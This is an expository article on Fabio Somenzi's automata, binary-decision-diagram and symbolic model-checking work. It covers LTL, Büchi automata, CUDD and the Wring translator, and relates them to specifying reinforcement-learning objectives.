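# Fabio Somenzi's automata and model-checking work as groundwork for specifying agent objectives

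## Temporal-logic specifications, automata and learning agents

Fabio Somenzi is a professor of electrical, computer and energy engineering at the University of Colorado Boulder. For most of his career he has worked on the formal verification of digital hardware, which uses algorithms to prove that a circuit design meets a written specification. Since 2018 he and his co-authors have also written about reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, and in particular about how to specify what an agent should achieve. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Somenzi, 2025), he earned his engineering degree at the Politecnico di Torino in 1980 with a thesis on generating test patterns for circuits. He was responsible for computer-aided digital design at the chip maker SGS-Thomson Microelectronics from 1982 to 1989, then moved to Boulder. He lists two books and over 200 papers. His group also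 wrote software for decision diagrams, a compact way to store Boolean functions. According to the University of Colorado Boulder, the software has been used in chip design, compilers and computer algebra. From 2020 to 2024 he was a co-investigator on a $500,000 grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for "Omega-Regular Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning".

The title of that grant refers to both halves of his career. An omega-regular objective is a requirement on unending behaviour that a finite automaton can recognise. Hardware engineers needed such requirements because a chip has no natural last step. For example, a circuit that shares a bus among several devices should answer every request for as long as the power is on. A robot that patrols a building similarly has a task with no natural last step.

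### Runs and formulas

The simplest model of a machine that runs forever is a transition system. It has a finite set of states, one of them initial, and a relation that determines which states can follow each state. Each state also has a set of labels for the basic facts that hold there. A run starts in the initial state and follows the relation forever. Replacing each state in the run with its set of labels gives an infinite word, and a specification refers only to this word.

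Suppose a robot moves among three cells. From the start cell it can stay, reach the goal or slip into a trap. The only way out of the trap leads to the goal. From the goal it can stay or return to the start. The goal cell is labelled *goal*, the trap cell is labelled *trap*, and the start cell has no label.

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying programs, describes sets of infinite words. Write $w^i$ for the word $w$ with its first $i$ letters removed. A label on its own is true of $w$ if it belongs to the first letter. The usual "not", "and" and "or" are available, and two temporal operators carry the rest:

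- X φ ("next") holds of $w$ if φ holds of $w^1$.
- ψ U φ ("until") holds of $w$ if φ holds of some $w^i$ and ψ holds of every $w^j$ with $0 \le j < i$.

From these come F φ ("eventually"), which abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ ("always"), which abbreviates ¬F¬φ.

The paper that opened the learning series, by Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, offers a typical requirement on an agent:

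(F G goal) ∧ (G ¬trap)

The formula means that the robot never enters the trap and eventually stays at the goal forever. The order of the operators matters. F G goal means that from some moment on the robot is always at the goal, whereas G F goal means only that it keeps returning there.

The run *start, start, goal, goal, goal, …* satisfies the formula because the robot stays at the goal from the third step on and never enters the trap. The run *start, goal, start, goal, …* also avoids the trap, and it satisfies G F goal because it visits the goal infinitely often, but it violates the formula because the robot keeps leaving the goal. The run *start, trap, goal, goal, …* violates the formula because the robot enters the trap, even though it then stays at the goal.

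An observer can detect the first failure at step two, when the robot enters the trap, because nothing it does later can repair it. The robot that shuttles between start and goal fails at no particular step, since even after a thousand round trips it could still settle at the goal and comply. Success can't be confirmed at any particular step either, because a robot that has sat at the goal for a thousand steps could still leave. Anyone who wants to reward an agent for meeting F G goal therefore has to decide when to give the reward, since the formula doesn't specify a time.

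### Büchi automata

An ordinary finite automaton reads a finite word and accepts the word if it finishes in an accepting state. A Büchi automaton reads infinite words, and a run on an infinite word has no final state, so acceptance is defined differently. The automaton has a finite set of states $Q$, an initial state $q_0$, a function $\delta$ that gives the possible next states for each state and letter, and a set of accepting transitions. It accepts a word if some run on that word takes accepting transitions infinitely often. The automaton is deterministic if $\delta$ always gives at most one next state. Otherwise it is nondeterministic and may have many runs on the same word.

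Three states suffice for the robot's requirement. Call them *waiting*, *committed* and *dead*:

- In *waiting*, a letter that contains *trap* leads to *dead*. Any other letter allows the automaton to remain in *waiting*, and a letter that contains *goal* also allows a move to *committed*.
- In *committed*, the letter *goal* leads back to *committed*, and this loop is the only accepting transition. Every other letter leads to *dead*.
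- Nothing leads out of *dead*.

On *start, start, goal, goal, …* the automaton can wait for two letters, commit on the third and then follow the accepting loop forever. On *start, goal, start, goal, …* it can wait forever without taking an accepting transition, or commit at a visit to the goal, in which case the run ends at the next letter. On *start, trap, goal, …* no run continues past the second letter.

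The choice between waiting and committing is unavoidable because no deterministic Büchi automaton recognises F G goal. If one did, then after any finite prefix, reading *goal* repeatedly would eventually trigger an accepting transition, since a word that continues with *goal* forever satisfies the formula. A word could therefore repeat *goal* until an accepting transition occurs, include one letter without *goal*, and continue this pattern forever. The automaton would accept this word because it triggers infinitely many accepting transitions, even though the robot leaves the goal infinitely often.

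Omega-regular objectives are exactly the sets of infinite words that Büchi automata accept. Every LTL formula describes one, and existing programs can translate the formula into a Büchi automaton. Some omega-regular objectives cannot be expressed in LTL. For example, no LTL formula over the label *goal* expresses "the robot is at the goal on every second step, wherever it may be in between."

### Agents, chance and reward

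A transition system can allow several next states without specifying who chooses among them or how likely each is. A Markov decision process (MDP) separates choice from chance. It has labelled states, as before, a set of actions, and a function $T$ that gives a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. A strategy maps the history so far to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. The simplest strategies, called positional, depend only on the current state and never randomise. Once the strategy is fixed, only chance remains, and every omega-regular objective has a definite probability of being satisfied.

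Suppose the robot has two actions at the start. *Dash* takes it to the goal with probability 0.8 and into the trap with probability 0.2. *Creep* takes it to the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it at the start. A robot that dashes and then stays at the goal meets the requirement with probability 0.8. A robot that creeps until it reaches the goal and then stays there meets it with probability 1, because the chance that it is still at the start after $n$ attempts is $0.5^n$, which tends to 0.

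Anyone who knows $T$ can work this out on paper. Reinforcement learning is for the case where nobody has written $T$ down. The agent acts, observes the next state, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts its strategy. Model-based methods first estimate the transition probabilities and then solve the estimated MDP. Model-free methods such as Q-learning skip the estimate and learn directly how good each action is in each state; the 2018 paper and most of its successors concern these. The usual measure of "good" is the expected discounted reward,

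$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_{t+1}\right],$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward after step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite. It also makes the agent impatient.

The robot shows how much that can matter. If we ignore the requirement to stay at the goal, a designer might give a reward of 1 when the robot first arrives there without having touched the trap. Dashing is then worth 0.8. Creeping is worth $0.5/(1 - 0.5\gamma)$, which is about 0.91 for $\gamma = 0.9$ but only 0.77 for $\gamma = 0.7$. Below $\gamma = 0.75$, dashing maximizes the expected discounted reward, even though it has a one in five chance of breaking a rule that the designer meant as absolute. The threshold depends on the probabilities in $T$, which the designer does not know. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) raise this difficulty for agents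 that run without resets in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, the newest paper in the series. They add that many learning algorithms become unstable as the discount factor approaches one, so choosing a very high $\gamma$ can create another problem.

Most designers write reward functions by hand. *Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021), which describes a software tool of the same name, compares this to programming in assembly language. It proposes that designers write the objective in a formal language and have a program compile it into rewards.

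### The verifier's question and the learner's

Model checking, the branch of verification for which Somenzi is known, takes a complete model and checks whether every run satisfies the specification. The three-cell world fails this check, and a model checker would return a run through the trap as evidence. It fails even if the robot always creeps and then stays at the goal, because one possible run is *start, start, start, …*, in which every attempt fails, violating F G goal. That run has probability zero, but it still counts because the check covers every possible run, regardless of probability.

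A learning agent must instead find the strategy most likely to comply with the specification, without knowing the model. For the robot, that strategy is to creep. Probabilistic model checking addresses an intermediate problem, computing the highest achievable probability of compliance when $T$ is known. It uses graph search and standard optimisation, but as Hahn and colleagues point out in the 2018 paper, these techniques don't work when $T$ is unknown.

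What the two questions share is a problem with memory. Put the robot at the goal and ask whether it is doing well. The cell alone does not settle the matter, since the robot may have come through the trap. A reward that depends only on the current state and action has the same blind spot, and Kazemi and colleagues give this dependence on history as the main reason for using automata in learning at all. The remedy is the product of the MDP and the automaton. Its states are pairs $(s, q)$, where $s$ is the agent's place in the world and $q$ is the automaton's state. For a deterministic automaton the transition probabilities are

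$$T^\times((s,q),a)((s',q')) = \begin{cases} T(s,a)(s') & \text{if } \delta(q, L(s)) = \{q'\} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $L(s)$ is the set of labels of $s$. The world moves exactly as it did before, and the automaton keeps the record. With a nondeterministic automaton, an action in the product also selects the automaton's next state, so the robot would choose both to stay at the goal and to commit. "At the goal with a clean record" and "at the goal after the trap" are now different states, and a strategy that looks only at the current pair can act on the difference. The requirement on history has become a requirement to take accepting transitions of the product infinitely often.

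A gambling problem from the *Mungojerrie* paper illustrates the gain. A gambler starts with 5 units, bets at even odds and wants to reach 7. She will quit if her wealth falls to 1 more than once. When she has 1 unit, whether she may continue depends on whether her wealth has fallen to 1 before, which the automaton's state records. The strategy the tool computes never lets her wealth fall to 1, and it succeeds with probability 5/7. One can check this by hand with one such strategy, which stakes 2 units at 5, 3 at 3 and 1 at 6. If $p$ is the chance of success from 5, then $p = \frac12 + \frac14\left(\frac12 + \frac12 p\right)$, which gives $p = 5/7$.

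The tool can find that strategy by reinforcement learning and confirm it by probabilistic model checking, using the same automaton for both. It builds the whole product of the model and the automaton only for model checking. During learning, an interpreter tracks the current state of each, step by step, and gives the agent its rewards.

The two tasks differ in their need for those rewards. A model checker can inspect the graph of the product and find the regions in which accepting transitions recur forever, but a model-free learner receives only a number at each step. The obvious reward, 1 for every accepting transition, can lead it to the wrong strategy. Hahn and colleagues compare a strategy that is certain to produce an accepting transition every ten steps with one that has a 0.5 probability of producing them at every step and otherwise produces none. The objective favours the first strategy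 because it always succeeds, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the first earns about 9.6 and the second an expected 50.

According to the NSF summary of the 2020 grant, any better translation must be faithful, so that greater reward means a higher probability of meeting the objective, and effective, so that algorithms learn from it quickly and reliably. Model checkers had never needed either property, because they did not use rewards. How much of the route from a formula to a trained agent did three decades of verification work already supply, and what did Somenzi and his co-authors have to add?

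## Binary decision diagrams, CUDD and symbolic model checking, 1989–2001

A model checker has to account for every state that a design can reach. Each memory element, or latch, in a circuit holds one bit, so a circuit with $n$ latches has $2^n$ possible states. With 100 latches that is about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, far too many to visit one at a time. Much of Somenzi's work after he moved to Boulder in 1989 concerns methods that instead store a whole set of states as one Boolean function, which takes the bits of a state and returns 1 if the state belongs to the set.

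This helps only if the functions have a compact form. Bryant's *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (1986) supplied one, the reduced ordered binary decision diagram, now usually called a BDD. Earlier authors had represented Boolean functions as graphs, but Bryant fixed the order in which a graph tests its variables and gave efficient algorithms for combining graphs.

### From a decision tree to a diagram

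A decision tree for a Boolean function tests the variables in a fixed order and ends in a leaf that holds the value, 0 or 1. With $n$ variables it can have $2^n$ leaves, so it is no smaller than a table of all the values. Two rules shrink it:

- Merge two leaves that hold the same value, and merge two nodes that test the same variable and have the same children.
- Delete a node if both its branches lead to the same place, and redirect its incoming arcs there.

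The tree for "$a$ or $b$" has three tests and four leaves, three of which hold 1. Once those three leaves merge, the test of $b$ that follows $a = 1$ leads to the same leaf either way, so the second rule deletes it, leaving two tests and two leaves.

Bryant proved that, for a given order of the variables, every function has exactly one reduced diagram and every other diagram for it is larger. The proof is by induction on the number of variables that the function depends on. The root must test the first of these variables, and its branches must lead to the diagrams for the functions obtained by setting that variable to 0 and to 1. Those functions depend on fewer variables, so their diagrams are unique by the induction hypothesis. As a result, two circuits compute the same function exactly when their diagrams match, and a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its diagram is the single leaf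 0. Both questions are hard in general, and with BDDs the difficulty lies in building the diagram, which may be enormous.

In practice nobody builds the tree first. Somenzi, in *Binary Decision Diagrams*, a survey chapter from 1999, describes how programs assemble diagrams from smaller ones. A single operation, if-then-else, is enough:

$$\mathrm{ite}(f, g, h) = (f \wedge g) \vee (\neg f \wedge h).$$

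For example, "$f$ and $g$" is $\mathrm{ite}(f, g, 0)$, and "not $f$" is $\mathrm{ite}(f, 0, 1)$. To compute it, let $x$ be the earliest variable that any of the three diagrams tests, and write $f_1$ and $f_0$ for $f$ with $x$ set to 1 and to 0. Then

$$\mathrm{ite}(f, g, h) = \mathrm{ite}\big(x,\ \mathrm{ite}(f_1, g_1, h_1),\ \mathrm{ite}(f_0, g_0, h_0)\big).$$

The program solves the two smaller problems and joins the answers with a node that tests $x$.

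Before it creates that node, it checks whether the two answers are the same. If they are, it needs no node. Otherwise it looks in the *unique table*, which lists every existing node by its variable and children, and reuses a match if there is one. Diagrams therefore stay reduced at all times, and all the functions in memory share their common parts. Equal functions are represented by the same node, so checking whether two functions are equal takes one comparison of memory addresses.

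A separate table, the cache, stores the results of earlier calls, so the program solves each pair of nodes only once. Computing "$f$ and $g$" therefore takes time at most proportional to the product of the two diagrams' sizes, rather than exponential in the number of variables. Bryant found the answer already in the table in 40% to 50% of lookups, and each hit can save a long chain of further calls. Real programs limit the cache's size and overwrite old entries, so they can't guarantee the time bound, but Somenzi reports that they seldom take exponential time.

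### Variable order and CUDD

The order of the variables can matter more than anything else. Take the function

$$x_1x_2 \vee x_3x_4 \vee x_5x_6.$$

If the diagram tests the variables in the order $x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_6$, it has 8 nodes, counting the leaves. If it tests $x_1, x_3, x_5$ first and then $x_2, x_4, x_6$, it has 16. Bryant explains the difference by imagining a processor that reads the bits one at a time. When the two bits of each pair arrive together, the processor needs to store only whether some pair has already been 1 and 1, and perhaps the last bit. When the second bits arrive only after all the first bits, it has to store all three first bits, which means distinguishing eight cases. With $n$ pairs, the two orders give $2n + 2$ and $2^{n+1}$ nodes, so twenty pairs need either 42 nodes or about two million.

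Bryant proved that the diagrams for integer multiplication grow exponentially whatever the variable order, and in his experiments some output bits needed more than 100,000 nodes once the numbers were longer than 10 bits. Finding the best order is intractable in general, so programs use a good one and improve it as they run. Swapping two neighbouring variables affects only the nodes that test them, so small changes take little computation. Sifting uses such swaps to move each variable up and down the order until it finds the best nearby position. In *dynamic reordering*, the program interrupts an operation when the diagrams grow past a threshold, reorders the variables and usually restarts the operation. Somenzi published on dynamic ordering with Panda and Plessier in 1994. By his own account, reordering often takes most of the running time when programs verify circuits with memory.

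CUDD, the Colorado University Decision Diagram package, implements these techniques in a software library. Somenzi (2023) explains in the package's manual, *CUDD*, that programmers can use it as a black box, with reordering done automatically. The package also reclaims the memory of diagrams that the program has released, and enlarges the cache until doing so stops helping. Programmers who need more speed can write their own recursive operations on the nodes, but their code must handle reordering that occurs partway through an operation. Besides ordinary BDDs, CUDD handles zero-suppressed diagrams, which suit very sparse sets, and algebraic decision diagrams.

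### Numbers at the leaves

An algebraic decision diagram (ADD) has the same structure as a BDD, but its leaves can hold values other than 0 and 1. *Algebraic Decision Diagrams and Their Applications* (Bahar, Frohm, Somenzi and colleagues, 1997) applied ADDs to matrix multiplication, shortest paths and linear algebra. An ADD can represent a matrix by using some variables to encode the row and others the column, with each entry stored in a leaf.

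The same device can store the transition probabilities of an agent's world. Take the robot from the previous section, which creeps from the start and reaches the goal with probability 0.5 on each attempt. Let $g$ be 1 if the robot is at the goal now and $g'$ be 1 if it is there after one step. If $g$ is 0, both values of $g'$ have probability 0.5, so the diagram skips the test of $g'$ and goes straight to a leaf holding 0.5. If $g$ is 1, the robot stays at the goal, so the test of $g'$ leads to the leaves 0 and 1. The diagram stores the whole matrix with two tests and three leaves.

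To find the chance of being at the goal after a number of steps, we assign 1 to the goal and 0 to the start, then repeatedly multiply the matrix by the current values and sum over $g'$. The value at the start becomes 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, approaching 1. CUDD provides multiplication, addition and maximum as operations on whole ADDs. With a second ADD for rewards and a maximum over actions, the same loop computes the best discounted reward in an MDP.

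The saving depends on regularity. If the robot's chances don't depend on whether the lights are on, the reduction rules delete every test of the light bit, and the diagram is no larger than it would be without lights. But leaves merge only when their numbers are equal. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook way to solve linear equations, keeps generating new numbers, which is presumably why Bahar and colleagues report an essentially negative result for it. They proposed a modified diagram that appears to avoid the problem in some cases.

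Somenzi's group was already working on probability before that paper appeared. In 1994, Somenzi, Hachtel, Macii and Pardo published symbolic algorithms for the steady-state probabilities of a finite state machine, the long-run share of time it spends in each state. A journal paper on the "Markovian analysis" of large machines followed in 1996. A machine whose inputs are random with fixed probabilities is a Markov chain, and an MDP also becomes one once an agent's strategy is fixed. These papers therefore share their mathematics with the later work on agents, though a Markov chain has no actions to choose.

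### Computing with sets of states

Symbolic model checking uses diagrams to explore a system one set at a time. Suppose the variables $x$ encode the present state and $y$ the next. One BDD, $T(x, y)$, records which moves are possible. The states that can move into a set $S$ in one step form its preimage:

$$\mathrm{Pre}(S)(x) = \exists y\,\big(T(x, y) \wedge S(y)\big).$$

The program computes "there exists" for a single bit by setting the bit to 0 and to 1 and joining the two results with "or". One preimage can cover an enormous number of states. For example, the set of states in which the first or the last of 100 latches holds 1 has about $9.5 \times 10^{29}$ members, but its diagram needs only two tests. Somenzi notes that almost all sets need exponentially large diagrams, so the method relies on real designs having more structure than random sets.

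Consider a corridor of five cells:

| Cell | Label | Possible next cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | goal | 2 |
| 2 | trap | 1, 3 |
| 3 | none (start) | 2, 4 |
| 4 | none | 3, 5 |
| 5 | goal | 4, 5 |

The previous section required the robot to avoid the trap and eventually stay at the goal forever. To find the cells from which it can do this, the calculation first finds the goal cells where it can stay forever. It starts with all the goal cells, $\{1, 5\}$, and repeatedly removes any cell with no move into the current set. Cell 1 is removed because it leads only to the trap, while cell 5 remains because it leads to itself, so the final set is $\{5\}$.

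The next calculation finds the cells from which the robot can reach cell 5 without touching the trap. It starts from $\{5\}$ and repeatedly adds every trap-free cell with a move into the current set, first cell 4 and then cell 3. Cell 2 also has a move into the set, but it is the trap, so the calculation stops at $\{3, 4, 5\}$. The robot can comply from its starting cell but not from cell 1, even though cell 1 is a goal cell.

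Both calculations end in a fixpoint, a set that another round leaves unchanged. Removing states from a large set gives the greatest fixpoint, and adding states to a small one gives the least. In symbols, with $\nu$ for greatest and $\mu$ for least,

$$Z = \nu Z.\ \big(\mathit{goal} \cap \mathrm{Pre}(Z)\big), \qquad Y = \mu Y.\ \big(Z \cup (\neg\mathit{trap} \cap \mathrm{Pre}(Y))\big).$$

Detecting a fixpoint takes almost no computation, because equal sets have the same diagram. A program can also work forwards from the initial state to find every reachable state. At each step, it may expand only the newly found states or include some old ones too. Somenzi advises choosing whichever set has a compact diagram, even if it contains more states.

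Hu reports in *Formal Hardware Verification with BDDs* that the basic reachability method could usually handle circuits with up to about a hundred latches, and that refined versions routinely handled a few hundred. Performance on any particular circuit was very hard to predict.

### Fair cycles and the strength of an automaton

Staying at the goal forever was easy to compute because every step had to satisfy the same condition. But a general Büchi automaton allows any number of other transitions between accepting ones. In a finite product of model and automaton, a run can keep taking accepting transitions only if it can reach a fair cycle, which is a cycle that contains an accepting transition. To verify that every run meets a specification, a model checker builds the automaton for the specification's negation and searches the product for a fair cycle, which would show a violation.

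The search can use one fixpoint inside another. Write $\mathrm{Pre}_{acc}(Z)$ for the states with an accepting transition into $Z$. The states from which some run takes accepting transitions infinitely often are

$$\nu Z.\ \mu Y.\ \big(\mathrm{Pre}_{acc}(Z) \cup \mathrm{Pre}(Y)\big).$$

The inner loop finds every state that can reach an accepting transition into $Z$. The outer loop then shrinks $Z$ to those states and starts again. With $n$ states, each loop can take up to $n$ rounds, so the number of preimage computations can grow as $n^2$.

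Many specifications don't need the nested search. In 1999 Somenzi published a paper with Bloem and Ravi on efficient decision procedures for linear-time properties. The possible savings depend on the automaton's strongly connected components, the largest groups of states in which every state can reach every other:

- In a *terminal* automaton, a run that enters an accepting component is certain to be accepted, whatever it reads afterwards. An automaton for F goal can have this form. One least fixpoint, a plain reachability search, suffices.
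- In a *weak* automaton, the transitions inside each component are either all accepting or all non-accepting. A run has to reach an accepting component and remain there, which takes one greatest fixpoint followed by one least fixpoint.
- A *strong* automaton mixes accepting and non-accepting transitions within a component, as the usual automaton for G F goal does. It needs the nested search.

The robot's automaton from the previous section is weak. Its *committed* state has only an accepting loop and its *waiting* state only a non-accepting one, so two separate loops were enough for the corridor. For a weak automaton, the number of preimages grows in proportion to $n$ rather than $n^2$. The time needed to compute each one still depends on the size of the diagrams.

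For strong automata, another approach is to find the strongly connected components of the product and check whether any contains an accepting transition. The component of a state $v$ consists of the states that $v$ can reach and that can reach $v$, so a forward and a backward search find it. A naive version can take $n$ steps to isolate a component of one state, and the total is again quadratic. In 2000 Somenzi, Bloem and Gabow published an algorithm that needs on the order of $n \log n$ symbolic steps.

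Running the two searches in lockstep, one step each in turn, achieves that bound. Suppose the forward search finishes first, after $k$ steps, having found the set $F$. Each step added at least one state, so $k$ is at most the size of $F$. The backward search has also found at least $k$ states by then, and each of these lies either in $v$'s component $C$ or outside $F$. If $V$ is the set of all states,

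$$k \le |C| + \min\big(|F \setminus C|,\ |V \setminus F|\big).$$

Finishing the backward search inside $F$ takes at most another $|C|$ steps. The algorithm then removes $C$ and handles $F \setminus C$ and $V \setminus F$ separately, since no component can contain states from both. The number of steps is therefore proportional to the number of states removed plus the size of the smaller remaining part. A state can fall into the smaller part at most $\log_2 n$ times, because each time the set containing it shrinks by at least half. Summing over all states gives a total proportional to $n \log n$.

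### From circuits to controllers

The corridor calculation assumes that the robot can pick every next cell, which it can't do in an MDP. Majumdar, Mallik and colleagues, in *A Flexible Toolchain for Symbolic Rabin Games under Fair and Stochastic Uncertainties* (2023), handle this by changing the preimage and keeping the fixpoints. For a system with random disturbances, one of their operators takes two sets, $S$ and $T$, and returns the states where some action keeps every possible outcome in $S$ and at least one in $T$.

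We can apply it to the robot that can dash or creep, with $S$ containing the start and the goal, and $T$ only the goal. Creeping qualifies because it leads only to the start or the goal, but dashing doesn't because it may end in the trap. Creeping repeatedly reaches the goal with probability 1, and the calculation shows this using only which outcomes are possible, without the 0.5 chance of success.

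Their software translates an LTL formula into an automaton and computes a controller using BDDs. It can run on CUDD or Sylvan, a newer library that spreads its work over many processor cores. In one test, a robot had to avoid obstacles, keep returning to a kitchen, and visit a table infinitely often exactly when requests for service kept arriving. In another, they solved a two-dimensional switching system with random noise at several levels of precision.

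| Problem | Time, CUDD | Time, Sylvan | Memory, CUDD | Memory, Sylvan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table-serving robot | 1 h 3 min | 2 min 55 s | 673 MiB | 1.1 GiB |
| Switch, least precise | 21 s | under 2 s | 324 MiB | 40 MiB |
| Switch, most precise | 2 min 24 s | 13 s | 573 MiB | 761 MiB |

The switch figures are for the harder of its two objectives. Majumdar and colleagues ran Sylvan with many threads on a 48-core machine and CUDD sequentially, so the times reflect the parallel hardware as well as the libraries. CUDD used less memory only on the larger problems. Still, the comparison documents a direct software link between Somenzi's verification work and temporal-logic control of a robot. The encoding can also be compact. In a separate problem about allocating shared resources in a computer program, the software encoded nearly 87 million states with 29 Boolean variables. CUDD solved that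 problem in about 1 hour 43 minutes, and Sylvan in just over 2 minutes.

Mungojerrie, the learning tool that Somenzi himself co-wrote, has no such link. According to the documentation by Hahn and colleagues, it stores its model as an explicit graph and doesn't use decision diagrams. It reads models in the language of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, but this doesn't require it to use PRISM's data structures. One of its worked examples has an environment of 16 nodes and a product of 48, small enough for a program to list every state.

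The larger obstacle for a model-free learner is that computing any preimage requires $T$, the complete record of possible moves. Majumdar and colleagues do not need to know the distribution of the noise, but they still need the system's dynamics and a bound on the disturbance. A model-free learner has only the transitions it has experienced so far. It could estimate a model first, but estimates such as 0.498 and 0.503 would occupy separate leaves of an ADD even if both true probabilities were 0.5, and much of the compression could be lost. The designer, however, supplies the whole automaton before learning starts, so its size and structure can be improved in advance, even when nothing is known about the agent's environment.

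## Translating temporal logic into small Büchi automata, 2000–2014

A model checker explores the product of the model and the automaton, so each extra automaton state can add another copy of the whole model. For a model with a million states, an 8-state automaton can produce up to 8 million product states, and a 5-state one up to 5 million. Some formulas need large automata however they are translated. *LTL translation improvements in Spot 1.0* (Duret-Lutz, 2014) describes a family of formulas that are true of a word only if it lists every value of an $n$-bit counter in turn. The smallest automaton for such a formula is a loop of $n2^n$ states, which is 24 for three bits and 10,240 for ten.

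Most formulas that designers write need far fewer states, but a simple translator can produce many more than necessary. Finding the smallest automaton takes too long in general. Even deciding whether two Büchi automata accept the same words is PSPACE-complete, as Clemente and Mayr (2012) point out in *Advanced Automata Minimization*, so every known algorithm for it can take exponential time. Practical translators use faster methods that remove some of the unnecessary states.

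Somenzi and Roderick Bloem, then his doctoral student, combined several methods for producing small automata in *Efficient Büchi Automata from LTL Formulae* (2000) and implemented them in a tool called Wring. Wring rewrites the formula, translates it into an automaton using a method that builds on an older construction, and then simplifies the automaton.

### How a formula becomes states

The construction first moves every negation inwards until it applies only to a label. This requires a counterpart to U called "release": φ R ψ abbreviates ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ). It means that ψ holds up to and including the first step at which φ holds, or forever if φ never does. The expansion rules then separate what each operator requires now from what it requires later:

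- φ U ψ = ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ U ψ))
- φ R ψ = ψ ∧ (φ ∨ X(φ R ψ))

Two special cases are F ψ = ψ ∨ X F ψ and G ψ = ψ ∧ X G ψ. The translator applies the rules until every remaining temporal operator is inside an X. It then multiplies out the result into a list of terms joined by "or", where each term joins labels, negated labels and X formulas by "and". A list of terms equivalent to the original formula is called a cover.

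Each term becomes a state. Its labels determine which letters the automaton can read on entering the state. The conjunction of its X formulas, with each X removed, must hold for the rest of the word, and the terms in a cover of that conjunction are the state's successors. The terms in the cover of the original formula are the initial states.

The rule for U would let a run choose X(φ U ψ) at every step and never reach ψ. To prevent this, the translator creates an accepting set for each U formula, containing every state whose term does not postpone fulfilling that formula. An accepting run must visit each of these sets infinitely often, so the result is a generalized Büchi automaton.

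Take the robot's requirement, $A$ = (F G goal) ∧ (G ¬trap), and let $B$ = (G goal) ∧ (G ¬trap). The rules give

$$A = (\mathit{goal} \wedge \neg\mathit{trap} \wedge \mathsf{X}B) \vee (\neg\mathit{trap} \wedge \mathsf{X}A), \qquad B = \mathit{goal} \wedge \neg\mathit{trap} \wedge \mathsf{X}B.$$

Only two distinct terms occur. The term containing X$A$ is the earlier *waiting* state, and the one containing X$B$ is *committed*. Both are initial, *waiting* leads to either, and *committed* leads only to itself. F G goal is the only obligation, and *waiting* postpones it, so the accepting set contains only *committed*. The earlier *dead* state is gone because neither term allows a letter with *trap*, so a run that reads such a letter stops.

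### Fewer terms from the same formula

Wring's first phase replaces the formula with an equivalent one that is easier to translate. For example, if φ implies ψ, then φ U ψ is equivalent to ψ, because φ U ψ requires φ or ψ to hold now, and ψ holds whenever φ does. The rule reduces (p ∧ q) U p to p, which removes an obligation and its accepting set. Deciding in general whether one formula implies another would be as hard as the problem Wring is meant to avoid, so Wring compares the formulas' structure and misses some implications.

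The second phase looks for better covers. Consider F p ∧ F ¬p, which requires p to be true at some step and false at some other. Plain expansion gives 8 different terms, and a better choice of covers leaves 5:

| Formula to cover | Plain expansion | Improved cover |
|---|---|---|
| F p ∧ F ¬p | p ∧ X F ¬p; ¬p ∧ X F p; X F p ∧ X F ¬p | p ∧ X F ¬p; ¬p ∧ X F p |
| F ¬p | ¬p; X F ¬p | ¬p; p ∧ X F ¬p |
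| F p | p; X F p | p; ¬p ∧ X F p |
| true | true | true |

In the first row, the third term is redundant because one of the first two is true whenever it is. The third term postpones both obligations, but every letter makes p either true or false and so meets one of them. In the second row, X F ¬p is shorter than p ∧ X F ¬p, but it would need a new state, whereas the longer term already has one. The longer term can safely replace the shorter one because the cover also contains ¬p, which covers the letters where p is false. The third row works the same way.

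Chip designers face a similar problem when they look for a small set of terms that computes a Boolean function, since fewer terms usually mean fewer gates. For this part of the translation, Somenzi and Bloem cite two methods from circuit design, McCluskey's 1956 method for finding such a set and a 1965 method for reducing the states of partly specified circuits. Somenzi had published exact and heuristic algorithms for reducing those states in 1994, according to his list of publications.

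The paper proves its procedure optimal, but only within one class of translations. A translator outside that class could still produce a smaller automaton, and Wring's implementation is heuristic.

### Simplifying the finished automaton

The third phase works on any Büchi automaton. It can remove a strongly connected component that contains no accepting cycle and leads to none, since no accepting run enters it. It can also remove from every accepting set any state that lies on no accepting cycle, since an accepting run visits such a state only finitely often. If one accepting set then contains another, the larger set is unnecessary, because visiting the smaller one infinitely often satisfies both.

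The five-state automaton for F p ∧ F ¬p begins with two accepting sets, one for F p and one for F ¬p. A run that loops forever in the state p ∧ X F ¬p never satisfies F ¬p, and one that loops forever in ¬p ∧ X F p never satisfies F p. The states p and ¬p lie on no cycle. These four states can therefore be removed from the accepting sets, which leaves only *true* in each. The two sets are now equal, so one can be dropped. The result is a terminal automaton, which a model checker can handle with a plain reachability search.

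Wring also compares states by simulation. State $r$ *directly simulates* state $q$ if:

- $r$ allows every letter that $q$ allows.
- $r$ belongs to every accepting set that contains $q$.
- For each successor of $q$, $r$ has a successor that directly simulates it.

To find all such pairs, a program starts with those that meet the first two conditions and repeatedly removes any that fail the third. The pairs that remain form another greatest fixpoint. If two states simulate each other, Wring can merge them. If a state leads to both $q$ and $r$, and $r$ simulates $q$, Wring can delete the arc to $q$. Suppose the robot's automaton could move either to a state that requires the goal forever or to one that only forbids the trap forever, and both states are accepting. The second accepts everything the first does, so the arc to the first is redundant.

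The condition on accepting sets is necessary. In the robot's automaton, *waiting* allows every letter that *committed* allows and can match each of its moves. If simulation ignored acceptance, Wring could delete every way into *committed*, leaving an automaton that accepts nothing.

*Reverse simulation* compares states by how runs can reach them instead of how runs can continue from them. Its third condition uses predecessors instead of successors, and it also requires $r$ to be initial if $q$ is. If $q$ and $r$ lead to the same state and $r$ reverse-simulates $q$, then any run that reaches that state through $q$ could go through $r$ instead, so the arc from $q$ is redundant. States that reverse-simulate each other can be merged.

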